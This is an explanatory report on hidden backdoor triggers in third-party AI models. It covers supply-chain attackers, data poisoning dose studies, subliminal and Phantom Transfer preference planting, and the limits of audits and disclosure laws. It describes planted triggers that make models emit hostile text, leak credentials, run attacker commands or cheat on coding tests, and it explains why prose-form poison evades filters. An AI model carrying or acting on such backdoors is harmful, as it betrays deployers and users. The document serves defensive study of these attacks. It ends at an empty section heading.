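# Hidden triggers in third-party AI models: what attackers can know and deployers cannot

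## What is a hidden trigger, and who knows about it?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a behaviour that someone deliberately put into it and that appears only under a condition they chose. Researchers call the condition the trigger and the resulting behaviour the payload. On all other input, the model works normally. Backdoors matter most to organisations that use models they did not train, because they see the finished model but little of how it was made.

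*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the danger with a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested sum, and approves or refuses the loan. Before accepting the classifier, the bank tests it on cases held back for the purpose and finds it as accurate as the company promised. But the bank cannot see that the company kept a way to get any application approved. A tiny change to the form, for instance in the last digits of the requested sum, turns a refusal into an approval, and the company can sell this service to applicants who would otherwise be refused. The bank's test was sound, but it measured accuracy on typical customers, whose forms almost never contain exactly this change.

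Concern about the supply chain goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which pointed out that people outsource training or download ready-made networks and then check little beyond accuracy on held-out examples. In the paper, a street-sign recogniser with a hidden trigger lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean images but mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it had a particular sticker on it.

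In the bank's story, the company is the supplier (the party that trains or provides the model) and the bank is the deployer (the organisation that uses it).

### What the deployer receives

A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on a great many stored numbers, the weights. The calculation runs in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers coming in by its weights, adds some constants and passes the sums through a simple fixed function, which Gu and colleagues write as

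aᵢ = φ(wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where w stands for the weights, b for the constants (which count as weights in the looser sense) and φ for the fixed function. The a's are the activations. They differ from one input to the next, while the weights stay the same once training is over.

To train a network, a program gives it examples with known answers, measures the error in the network's answers, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Nobody writes down a rule such as "refuse if the income is below this figure". Whatever rule the network ends up following is spread over thousands or billions of numbers, none of which means much by itself, so a deployer who holds the weights still cannot read them as a programmer reads source code. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that organisations can often audit open-source software but may be unable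 to audit a model's weights in the same way. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) adds that weights, unlike a system's stored memory, cannot be checked entry by entry.

Many deployers also fine-tune the model, which means training a finished, general model further on a smaller dataset so that it learns, for example, a bank's products or a hospital's forms. Fine-tuning is far cheaper than training from scratch because it starts from the supplied weights, including whatever they already contain.

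How much a deployer can examine depends on its access to the model. A deployer with black-box access, such as a customer using a model over the internet, can only send inputs and read outputs. A deployer with white-box access, such as anyone who downloads an open-weight model, has the weights and can also measure activations. NIST uses these terms to describe what an attacker knows, while Goldwasser and colleagues use them to describe what the person checking the model can examine, which is the useful sense for the deployer's problem. White-box access in this sense does not normally include the training data, and it does not guarantee that the deployer will find a backdoor. For some simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient check of the weights can tell a backdoored model from a clean one.

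### The rule a backdoored model follows

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, put the idea into one line. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the model gives output y to input x, and T for the trigger. Then

p(y | x) = pᵗ(y | x) if T is in x, and p(y | x) = pᵇ(y | x) otherwise.

The baseline distribution pᵇ is the model's normal behaviour. The target distribution pᵗ is the behaviour the attacker wants, which is usually harmful. In one test case that Bullwinkel and colleagues took from earlier experiments, the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and the payload is a fixed hostile sentence, whatever the user asked for. In another of their test cases, the payload is program code with security holes. That code still varies with the request, so the rule has to be defined in terms of distributions rather than a single answer.

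Gu and colleagues define the trigger as any property of the input that the attacker chooses, expressed as a function that returns 1 when the property holds and 0 when it does not. This is broader than the phrase "T is in x", which suggests a particular string of characters. A sticker on a road sign qualifies, and so does the altered loan form. Two altered forms need not share any digits, because in the formal version of the bank's case, a secret key and the applicant's own data together determine the change.

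Real models follow the rule only roughly. They sometimes miss the trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that some of their models also responded to fragments of it. An attacker can judge a backdoor by two measurements. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the payload appears. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model still behaves normally. The bank's accuracy check measures neither. It tests only the second half of the rule, the part after "otherwise", so a model can score perfectly whatever the first half is.

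### Malicious code, jailbreaks and adversarial examples

People easily mistake three other problems for backdoors, and the usual remedies for them do not carry over.

A language model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and an attacker can tamper with either, as Microsoft explains in its account of the research by Bullwinkel and colleagues. Malicious code hidden in a model file can take over a computer as soon as someone loads the file. Ordinary malware scanners are the first defence against this. A backdoor in the weights adds no code, so the computer performs the same multiplications and additions as for a clean model, with somewhat different numbers. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that file formats such as SafeTensors therefore help against hidden code but do not change the model's behaviour.

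A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round the restrictions on what a model may output. A user writes it after the model's release, exploiting a weakness that nobody planted. NIST describes a case in which an attacker poisons the training data so that a certain word or phrase lifts the restrictions on any request. This is a backdoor because someone planted the weakness and knew the phrase beforehand, although from the outside it looks like an unusually good jailbreak.

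The closest thing to a hidden trigger is an adversarial example, an input with a small, deliberate alteration that makes a model err. Honestly trained models are vulnerable to many of them. In an earlier attack that Gu and colleagues cite, the attackers searched for sticker patterns on road signs that would fool an honestly trained network. In *BadNets*, the attacker first picks a sticker, as inconspicuous as desired, and then trains the network to respond to it. Anyone may find an adversarial example, whereas the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues construct require a secret key. These backdoors also need a smaller change to the input. For an input of d numbers, they need a change of about d to the power ε, where ε is a small positive number, while a natural adversarial example needs one on the order of √d.

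Gu and colleagues expected that progress against adversarial examples would not also deal with backdoors, for a reason that still seems right. Neural networks are meant to notice features of their inputs and treat inputs with those features differently. A backdoor is learned in this normal way, but it is behavior the deployer did not ask for.

### Three attackers

So far we have assumed that the attacker is the company that trained the model. Two other parties can also insert a backdoor, and what the supplier and the deployer know depends on who inserted it.

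**Attacker A is a supplier who controls training.** This is the company in the bank's story, and no attacker has more freedom. In Gu and colleagues' account, the supplier may add examples to the training data, change the learning algorithm's settings, or write the weights by hand. The only constraint is that the model must reach the accuracy the customer demands on held-out examples. The supplier can't see those examples but doesn't need to, since a model that is good at the ordinary task will pass any ordinary test of it.

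**Attacker B is an outsider who poisons the data.** Developers train language models on text from the public internet, so an outsider can plant documents where the supplier is likely to collect them. The supplier then trains on them and unknowingly builds in the backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025) found that the number of documents needed hardly grows with the size of the model, so scale alone gives the largest suppliers little protection. A supplier who looked for these documents might not recognise them. Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (*Winter Soldier*, 2026) showed that a model can learn a planted behaviour without any example of it in the training data.

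Because Attacker B is an outsider, they cannot control the rest of the data or later stages of training, and they cannot find out whether the attempt worked until the supplier lets people use the model.

**Attacker C is an intermediary who alters a model's weights and republishes them.** The original supplier may be honest and its model clean, but the deployer downloads the altered copy. The change can be very small. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, a single-author preprint, Tanveer (2026) made Phi-2, a model with 2.78 billion parameters, produce a short marker text on cue by altering about 0.0002% of the entries (some 5,600 numbers). On eight reference prompts, the altered model ranked the same continuation first as the original at every position he checked. Eight prompts are little evidence about the rest of the model's behaviour, and Tanveer doesn't claim otherwise. An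 intermediary can also leave the weights unchanged. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes an attacker who changes only a template distributed with the weights, which requires no access to the training data or the deployer's systems, only the ability to publish where deployers download models.

A checksum, a short fingerprint used to verify a downloaded file, is a weak defence against attacker C. It proves that the file is the one the publisher meant to distribute, so if the publisher is the attacker, the malicious file will pass the check. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, extends the point to signatures, lineage records and similar documentation, which clarify a model's history but don't establish that it behaves safely.

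Still, only attacker C leaves an untouched original. A deployer who can get hold of it can compare the two sets of weights number by number. The comparison shows that someone changed the model, but people also change models for legitimate reasons. For example, Cisco (2026) points out that some releases in NVIDIA's Nemotron family are publicly documented as building on weights from Alibaba's Qwen family. A deployer would expect those releases to differ from the original, and would still have to work out whether all the changes were harmless.

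The table sets out what each party typically knows in the three cases.

| Case | Attacker | Supplier | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: supplier controls training | Trigger, payload, training data and every choice made in training | The same, being the attacker | Results of its own tests; the weights, if it has white-box access; usually not the training data |
| B: outsider poisons data | Trigger, payload and the planted examples; not the remaining data, and not whether the attempt worked until the model is open to use | The data and the training process, but not that some of the data is hostile, nor the trigger or payload | The same as in case A |
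| C: intermediary republishes altered weights | Trigger, payload, the original weights and the alteration; usually not the original training data | Its own data and original weights; nothing about the altered copy | Results of its own tests and the altered weights; also the original weights, if they are public and it knows which model to compare |

The deployer never knows the trigger. The supplier knows it only in case A, where it has every reason to keep quiet. In case B the supplier doesn't know it either, so it can truthfully say that it built in no backdoor and still deliver a model that has one. If a dishonest employee planted the backdoor, that employee would have the powers of attacker A, while management would be as ignorant as the supplier in case B. A business would normally start by asking the supplier, but this tells the deployer little when the model does have a backdoor.

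The deployer's remaining option is to search for the trigger. An attacker needs only one condition that works, while the deployer must rule out at least every condition that could reach the model in actual use. If the deployer finds one trigger with a harmful payload, it has enough reason to return the model. If it finds none, it has learned only about the conditions it tried, unless it makes further assumptions.

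NIST observes that backdoor attacks need control over the data during training and over the input at the time of use, so knowing the trigger is of little use to someone who cannot put it in the model's input. In the bank's case that part is easy, since applicants fill in their own forms. The bank knows neither the trigger nor the payload. If an altered form turned up in its tests, the bank would see one more approved loan and would have to notice that this one should have been rejected.

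## What can a deployer see of a model that someone else trained?

How a deployer can search for a trigger depends on what the supplier makes available. Some suppliers only let deployers send prompts to the model online and receive its responses, while a few publish nearly everything they used to make the model. Several common arrangements lie in between, and each allows checks that are impossible under a more closed one.

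### From a web address to the full training record

A deployer with the least access has only an API, an interface through which its programs send text to the supplier's computers and get text back. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed thirteen companies, eight of which offered their flagship model this way, including Anthropic with Claude 4. With this black-box access, the deployer can measure accuracy, as the bank did, but it may not know how large the model is. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points on the Index's questions about the model itself, which cover its size and architecture, among other things.

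An API customer also can't be sure that the model it tested is the one it will be using next month, because the supplier can replace the model behind the same address. Amazon, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI disclosed no protocol for numbering and retiring versions, and Wan and colleagues note that this makes it harder for customers to know which version they have. The supplier receives every test prompt, so if it is the attacker, it can see which triggers the deployer has tried.

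Some suppliers also let deployers fine-tune a model through the API, as OpenAI has done with GPT-4.1. The deployer uploads examples, the supplier trains the model on them on its own machines, and the deployer gets access to the adjusted model. The deployer knows this part of the training completely and can compare the model's answers before and after it, but never sees the weights. Fine-tuning also adds a new risk, because an outsider who can slip examples into the deployer's upload can poison the model.

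The deployer of an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash can download the weights, keep them unchanged for years, test them in private, and record the activations on any input. It can also run a scanner, a program that looks for traces of a backdoor in the weights or activations. But it still doesn't learn how the weights were produced. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* quotes researchers at F5 Labs, who found that the suppliers of Chinese open-weight models mostly do not disclose their training data and that nothing guarantees the integrity of the training pipeline.

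Many open-weight models are modified versions of earlier ones. A deployer who also has the earlier model can compare the two sets of weights, as in the case of attacker C. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to train a backdoor into Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the altered model was run through OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI, the trigger made it hand over project credentials. A deployer who compared that copy with Alibaba's original would see immediately that the weights differed, but not that the difference involved credentials. The comparison would not reveal a backdoor that was already in the original, because both models would contain it.

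The deployer can use the base model only if they know which one it was. Wan and colleagues found that seven of the thirteen companies disclosed which models their flagship was derived from.

The most open arrangement adds the full training data and the training code. Olmo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is an example. The Index leaves out non-profit developers, and among its thirteen companies only IBM released code that lets others train and run the model. With data and code, a deployer can search the documents, see the order in which the developer used them, and in principle repeat the training. IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B, a small model by current standards, cost $10 million in total, including $2 million for the final pre-training run, and few deployers would spend that much to check a supplier. Even with the data and code, a deployer has only the supplier's word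 that the published data are what the supplier used, and might not recognise the trigger in them.

### Why the weights do not explain the model

A model's weights determine how it responds to any input, and a deployer that has them can measure a great deal but interpret little of it. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, each of the 28 layers passes on 3,584 numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A 500-token prompt therefore produces about 50 million activations. The deployer can save all of them but has no way to look up what they mean. A single activation seldom stands for a single idea, because models tend to spread one idea over many activations and use each activation for many ideas.

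Researchers can decode some of these patterns. If they have labelled examples of a behaviour, they can train a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's activations whether the behaviour is present. But they have to know which behaviour to look for, and no method yet turns a language model's weights into a complete list of what the model will do.

A better dictionary would solve only part of the problem, because a model produces activations only when it runs on a particular input. If a deployer records activations on ten thousand ordinary loan applications and none contains the trigger, the recordings may show little of the computation that leads to the payload. Looking inside the model gives the deployer more information about each test, but the deployer still has to choose which inputs to test.

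Alignment auditing is the search for behaviour that nobody has described in advance. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) cites Marks and co-authors (2025) for this aim and describes such searches as feasible but laborious. The paper's method needs the weights of the suspect model and a public reference model that the deployer believes to be clean, which may come from a different model family.

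The deployer first runs about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect model and records its activations. It then fine-tunes the reference model to reproduce them, by minimising

(1/N) Σₓ Σₗ ‖ hₗʳ(x) − hₗˢ(x) ‖²

where x runs over the N prompts, l over the layers, and hₗʳ and hₗˢ are the activations of the reference and the suspect at layer l. The reference learns to imitate the suspect on ordinary input. It learns nothing about the trigger, which those prompts almost certainly don't contain. Next, the deployer gives both models a fresh set of prompts and ranks them by how far apart the two sets of activations lie. A large gap means that the suspect is computing something the imitation had no chance to learn.

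In one test, Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to answer with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentioned him. Prompts with the trigger produced a gap 204 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, compared with 3.7 for near misses. Another model responded only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a view on policy. Its gap was 7 standard deviations above the average with the trigger and again 3.7 for near misses. The trigger still produced a larger gap, but a deployer could much more easily confuse triggered prompts with near misses.

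This gives the deployer a list of prompts that deserve a closer look. Someone still has to read the list and work out what the top entries have in common. The list can only include prompts from the test set. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts, written by a language model that wasn't told any backdoor existed. But they specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would include something similar. That assumption is reasonable for Harry Potter. None of their test models had a trigger computed from a secret key, like the altered loan form, and it is hard to say what an ordinary prompt close to that would look like.

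### Fine-tunes, merges and adapters

The models discussed so far came from one supplier, or at most a supplier and an intermediary. A model on a public download site may have passed through more parties, each of which may have trained it on data that the next never saw.

Fine-tuning is the most familiar way to rework a model. An adapter is a cheaper variant: its maker leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional numbers that the deployer loads on top. In the common form called LoRA, the addition to a weight matrix W is the product of two thin matrices:

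W′ = W + BA

If W has 3,584 rows and columns, it holds about 12.8 million numbers. With B and A only 16 numbers wide, the adapter needs about 115,000, less than 1% of that. Adapters are therefore small files that are easy to share. A deployer who downloads one has the entire change but still can't tell from the numbers what it does.

A merge combines the weights of several models, in the simplest case by averaging them. The person who makes the merge needs no training data and may know as little about those models as the deployer does. Compression stores each weight with fewer digits, which changes nearly every weight slightly. This makes a small malicious change harder to find by comparing the compressed model with the original.

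Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in joint guidance, described by Help Net Security, that an open-weight model may have been fine-tuned, merged or compressed before an organisation gets hold of it. These changes can weaken the original developer's protections without affecting how well the model performs its tasks. The companies recommend cryptographic signatures, on the grounds that "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is".

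An open base model doesn't make the models built on it open either. One of the models that Haselhorst and colleagues examined was an adapter for Olmo 3 that had learned to cheat on coding tests. Anyone can look up what the Allen Institute trained Olmo 3 on. But unless the adapter's maker also publishes its training data, the deployer doesn't know what produced the adapter's weights, which are the part that matters most.

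### Why suppliers keep the data to themselves

Suppliers have commercial reasons to keep their training data secret. In a lawsuit against California at the end of 2025, xAI argued that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company later added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. This argument has some merit, because suppliers use broadly similar methods and much of the same public text, so the selection of data is one of the things that can set a model apart.

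Copyright gives suppliers another reason not to disclose their training data. A supplier that lists the books it trained on gives their authors evidence for a lawsuit, and Anthropic settled one such lawsuit for $1.5 billion. Wan and colleagues say that ongoing litigation discourages suppliers from being open about their data. Some suppliers also train on what users type into their products, so publishing that data would reveal users' private conversations.

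The training data is also too large for a person to read. Alibaba says it trained Qwen 3 on about 36 trillion tokens, which would take someone reading nonstop at 250 words a minute roughly 200,000 years. A deployer would have to search such a dataset with a program, and would need some idea of what to search for.

The Index shows how much suppliers disclose. It has twelve questions about how a company acquired its data and five about the data's properties: size, languages, subject areas, whether a third party has access, and whether an outsider could replicate the dataset from the description. The table gives the share of these questions for which each company earned a point in the 2025 edition, according to Wan and colleagues.

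| Company and model | Release | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Open weights | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | Open weights | 92% | 0% |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | API | 58% | 40% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Open weights | 33% | 20% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | API | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | API | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Open weights | 17% | 20% |
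| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | Open weights | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | API | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI, o3 | API | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Midjourney V7 | API | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral, Mistral Medium 3 | API | 0% | 0% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | API | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 31% | 15% |

Eight of the thirteen companies scored zero on data properties. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, three of the most influential publishers of open weights, each got one point, for stating how much data they used. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, concludes that openness correlates with transparency but doesn't guarantee it. Even a good score gives a deployer less assurance against backdoors than it seems to, because several data acquisition questions cover only the five largest sources of a given kind, and an attacker would have no reason to restrict planted examples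 to those.

The average score across all hundred questions fell from 58 points in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because Wan and colleagues replaced more than half of the questions and made several others stricter. The differences between companies are more informative. IBM earned every point on training data although it faces the same courts and competitors as the rest, which supports Wan and colleagues' view that secrecy is largely a choice. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and the four companies with that focus earned, on average, about five times as many points as the others on the questions about data, computing power and other inputs to training. Business customers may ask for this information, or their suppliers may have less to hide, but the Index doesn't show which explanation is right.

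### What disclosure law gives a deployer

In the European Union, Article 53 of the AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to write documentation for three audiences (European Commission, *Article 53*, consolidated text of 27 July 2026). The authorities get the most information. On request, they can obtain technical documentation that covers how the supplier trained and tested the model and how it performed in evaluations, but they must keep it confidential.

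Companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems get a different document. It must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, but the supplier may protect its trade secrets and confidential business information. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, licence and input formats. On training data, the Annex requires only information "including the type and provenance of data and curation methodologies". A supplier could plausibly satisfy this with a few paragraphs on web text, licensed archives and filtering. The Annex doesn't mention access to the data or a search for backdoors. The recipients named in this provision don't include organisations that only buy a finished product.

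The Act exempts many open models from both documents. A supplier owes neither if it releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, architecture and usage information, unless the Act classifies the model as having systemic risk. Deployers who download such a model may therefore be entitled to less documentation than those who rent a closed model, although only those who download it can examine the weights.

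The third document is a public summary of the training content, and the exemption for open models doesn't cover it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline". According to PYMNTS, a business news site, suppliers must name the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of data taken from each, or the top 5% if they are small or medium-sized companies. This is more than many of them disclosed before. But an outsider who wants to poison a model can plant documents on a small site outside the top 10%, which the list would omit, or on a large site where anyone may post, which the list would name without identifying the planted pages. The summary has a different purpose, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives copyright holders as its example of the people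 it should help.

California's law AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems that developers have made available to Californians since 2022. Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to publish a summary of their training data covering twelve topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points, the collection period, and whether the data contain personal information or protected works. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, notes that the law has no general exemption for open-weight models and that it counts fine-tuning as a substantial modification if it materially changes what the system does or how well. Deployers might therefore also get summaries from some of the people who rework and republish models, if those people comply.

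The summaries are deliberately coarse. According to a commentary by the law firm ECJ Law, an earlier version of the bill called for a description of each dataset, but the legislature replaced this with a "high-level summary", partly because detailed disclosures might let competitors work out what data a supplier used. The firm says that a single summary of all datasets would arguably defeat the law's purpose, but it expects some developers to claim that this is enough. OpenAI's disclosure groups the data behind its systems into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Categories this broad are little help to a deployer looking for a planted document.

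xAI is challenging even this much disclosure in court, claiming that the law violates its right to free speech and takes its trade secrets without compensation. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that a federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law during the case because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win. The company appealed. The appeal judges seemed sceptical of its position at the hearing on 18 November, according to Atkins's *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026). They had published no decision by 28 November, and the duty to disclose remained in force.

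## Would the training data reveal the trigger?

Disclosure laws require far less than giving anyone the training data itself. If a supplier did hand over every document, and the deployer had programs to search them and staff to read them, the chance of finding the trigger would depend first on how much the attacker had to plant. For language models, that can be very little.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

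Researchers used to measure a poisoning attack as a share of the training data, which made large models look safer. An attacker who needed 0.1% of a dataset of 260 billion tokens would have to plant 260 million tokens where the supplier would collect them. Souly and colleagues doubted that the share determined whether an attack worked, so they trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget well. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and trained every combination three times.

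Each poisoned document contained a piece of real text, then the trigger, then several hundred randomly chosen tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, the rise was above 200 at the end of training for models of every size, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

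The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They summarised the results with a fitted curve,

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples in it. For 30 poisoned examples, the curve gives a success rate of 80% in a dataset of 1,000 and 76% in a dataset of 100,000. A hundred times more data costs the attacker four percentage points. Other formulas would fit about as well, as Souly and colleagues warn, so the curve shouldn't be stretched far beyond these experiments. In a similar test through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to answer in German on cue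 more than 80% of the time, at every dataset size they tried.

The study does not show that 250 poisoned documents are enough for every backdoor in every model. The figure comes from a backdoor that produces gibberish, which is about the simplest payload there is. The study's largest dataset is also less than 1% of the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba reports for Qwen 3, so applying the figure to a model of that kind is an extrapolation. Further clean training weakened the backdoors, slowly in pretraining (the long first stage, on general text) and almost completely after 100,000 clean examples in one fine-tuning experiment.

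In a follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful payload, a command that downloads and runs a program of the attacker's choosing, under more realistic training. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. With a rare string as the trigger and 0.1% of the tokens poisoned (about 500,000 documents), one of the 4-billion-parameter models issued the command on 20% of test prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the rate fell to 1.4%. Both figures count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, and each comes from a single training run.

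So ten times the number of documents that sufficed for gibberish barely worked when the payload had to survive much more training. The number needed for a reliable harmful payload is still unknown but probably well above 250. Larger models were not safer here either. When the trigger was an ordinary file path containing the word "anthropic", the attack's success rate at the 0.1% dose rose from 13% in the smallest model to 52% in the middle one and 93% in the largest.

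### What a random audit would find

The simplest way to check a dataset is to read a random sample of it. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, a poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the data for the 13-billion-parameter model. To work out what a sample would catch, we also need the number of documents in the dataset, and here an assumption is necessary. At an average of 1,000 tokens each, 260 billion tokens make 260 million documents. A deployer who draws 100,000 of these at random then has a chance of

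1 − (1 − 250/260,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 9%

of including even one poisoned document. If the average document had 500 tokens, there would be twice as many of them and the chance would be about 5%. For a 95% chance, the deployer would have to draw roughly 3.1 million documents, and one person reading a document a minute would need 26 years of full-time work to get through them. In a dataset as large as Qwen 3's, under the same assumption, a sample of 100,000 would include one of 250 poisoned documents about 0.07% of the time.

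A reviewer whose sample includes a poisoned document might not recognise it. Half a page of normal text that breaks off into random characters looks like a corrupted file, and a web-scale dataset contains many corrupted files. Seeing the same odd string before the gibberish in a second document would reveal the attack, but the chance that a sample of 100,000 documents contains two poisoned ones is about 0.4%.

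A program that reads all 260 million documents avoids the sampling problem, but it still needs a pattern to search for. In earlier attacks, the poisoned documents were imitation chats with a recognisable format, in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the payload. Hu and colleagues compared these transcripts with documents that state the rule in prose, such as a note on a software change saying that a certain file path now calls for a certain command. The prose documents have no format for a filter to search for, and they also worked much better. With file paths as the trigger, they produced the 93% success rate in the largest model, compared with 3% for the transcripts.

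Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training on conversations overwrites a learned pattern of response more easily than a learned fact. Whatever the explanation, an attacker who writes this way can conceal the attack without making it less effective. But the documents still state the trigger and the payload in plain language, so a suspicious reader who came across one could work out its purpose.

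### Training data that looks harmless

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and co-authors described in 2025, even a suspicious reader would find nothing amiss in the training data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A "teacher" model told to love cats continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a program discards every answer that contains anything else. A "student" model trained on 10,000 of these number-only lists may then name the cat as its favourite animal.

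This effect has limits as a means of attack. Nief and colleagues could produce it only by training an adapter that was neither too narrow nor too wide, and it disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. It also depended on the surrounding text. One student with a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it saw the same standing instructions as in training, but in 13% without them, against a baseline of 9%. The student usually also has to be a copy of the teacher's base model, which an outsider can't arrange if the supplier keeps that model private.

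Some later variants use ordinary language. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that a teacher model can pass on a preference through faithful paraphrases of other people's text. A student's preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to that preference and by 18 when the text contradicted it. But the teacher and student were again the same model.

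Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, overcame that restriction. They told a teacher model to answer everyday requests briefly and to feel warmly about a subject such as the United Kingdom. They then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns (such as "Parliament" or "sterling") or in which another language model detected the slightest sympathy for the country. The remaining answers look like a dataset for teaching brevity. For example, when asked to explain what an API is, the teacher replied "A software intermediary." Student models from other families still picked up the preference. When the subject was Ronald Reagan, Qwen3-14B, trained on answers from Google's Gemma-3, went from never naming him in reply to questions about its favourites to naming him 96% of the time. When the subject was Catholicism, the same student model reached only 12%.

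Draganov and colleagues then tried eleven ways of cleaning the data, several of which no real supplier could carry out. They told a language model exactly how the attack worked and what it promoted, and had it remove suspicious answers. The model removed a list of party supplies that included "bin liners", presumably because the phrase is British. They had another model paraphrase every answer. They also trained a classifier on labelled examples of the poison, but its accuracy at sorting answers into five categories was about 30%, compared with 20% for guessing. None of these measures reliably stopped the attack, and they also failed against versions in which the preference appeared only after a password.

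Phantom Transfer's weak point is that it needs a large share of the data to be poisoned. In the main experiments, every example was. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean data, they found that success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number, so 2,000 out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues had found the opposite for conspicuous triggers. An outsider who plants pages on the web will hardly ever control 40% of what a model learns from, but a company that sells ready-made fine-tuning data controls all of it, as does a malicious supplier.

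The poison also leaves a statistical trace. According to *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026), simple text embeddings are enough to reveal the topic of the hidden preference, even to someone who doesn't know what to look for. Embeddings represent words and sentences as lists of numbers, with similar meanings close together. The method compares the suspect data with clean data of the same kind, or with an estimate of it. This is compatible with the findings of Draganov and colleagues, who tried to pick out the individual bad examples, because a preference too faint to see in any one answer can still be visible in the average of thousands. A supplier who finds it can reject the whole dataset.

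Harmless-looking data can also implant a behaviour without relying on a teacher's hidden preference. Draganov and colleagues cite work by Betley and co-authors (2025) in which a model that learned a set of facts about Hitler took on a Hitler persona. Each fact may be true and innocuous, but the model infers the persona from the set. Betley and co-authors call backdoors that arise through this kind of generalisation inductive backdoors. Checking examples one at a time can miss the payload, because it depends on what they have in common. An attacker may not even have to write new data. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes logit-linear selection, a technique that passes on a bias only through the choice of existing examples.

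### Backdoors that bypass the data

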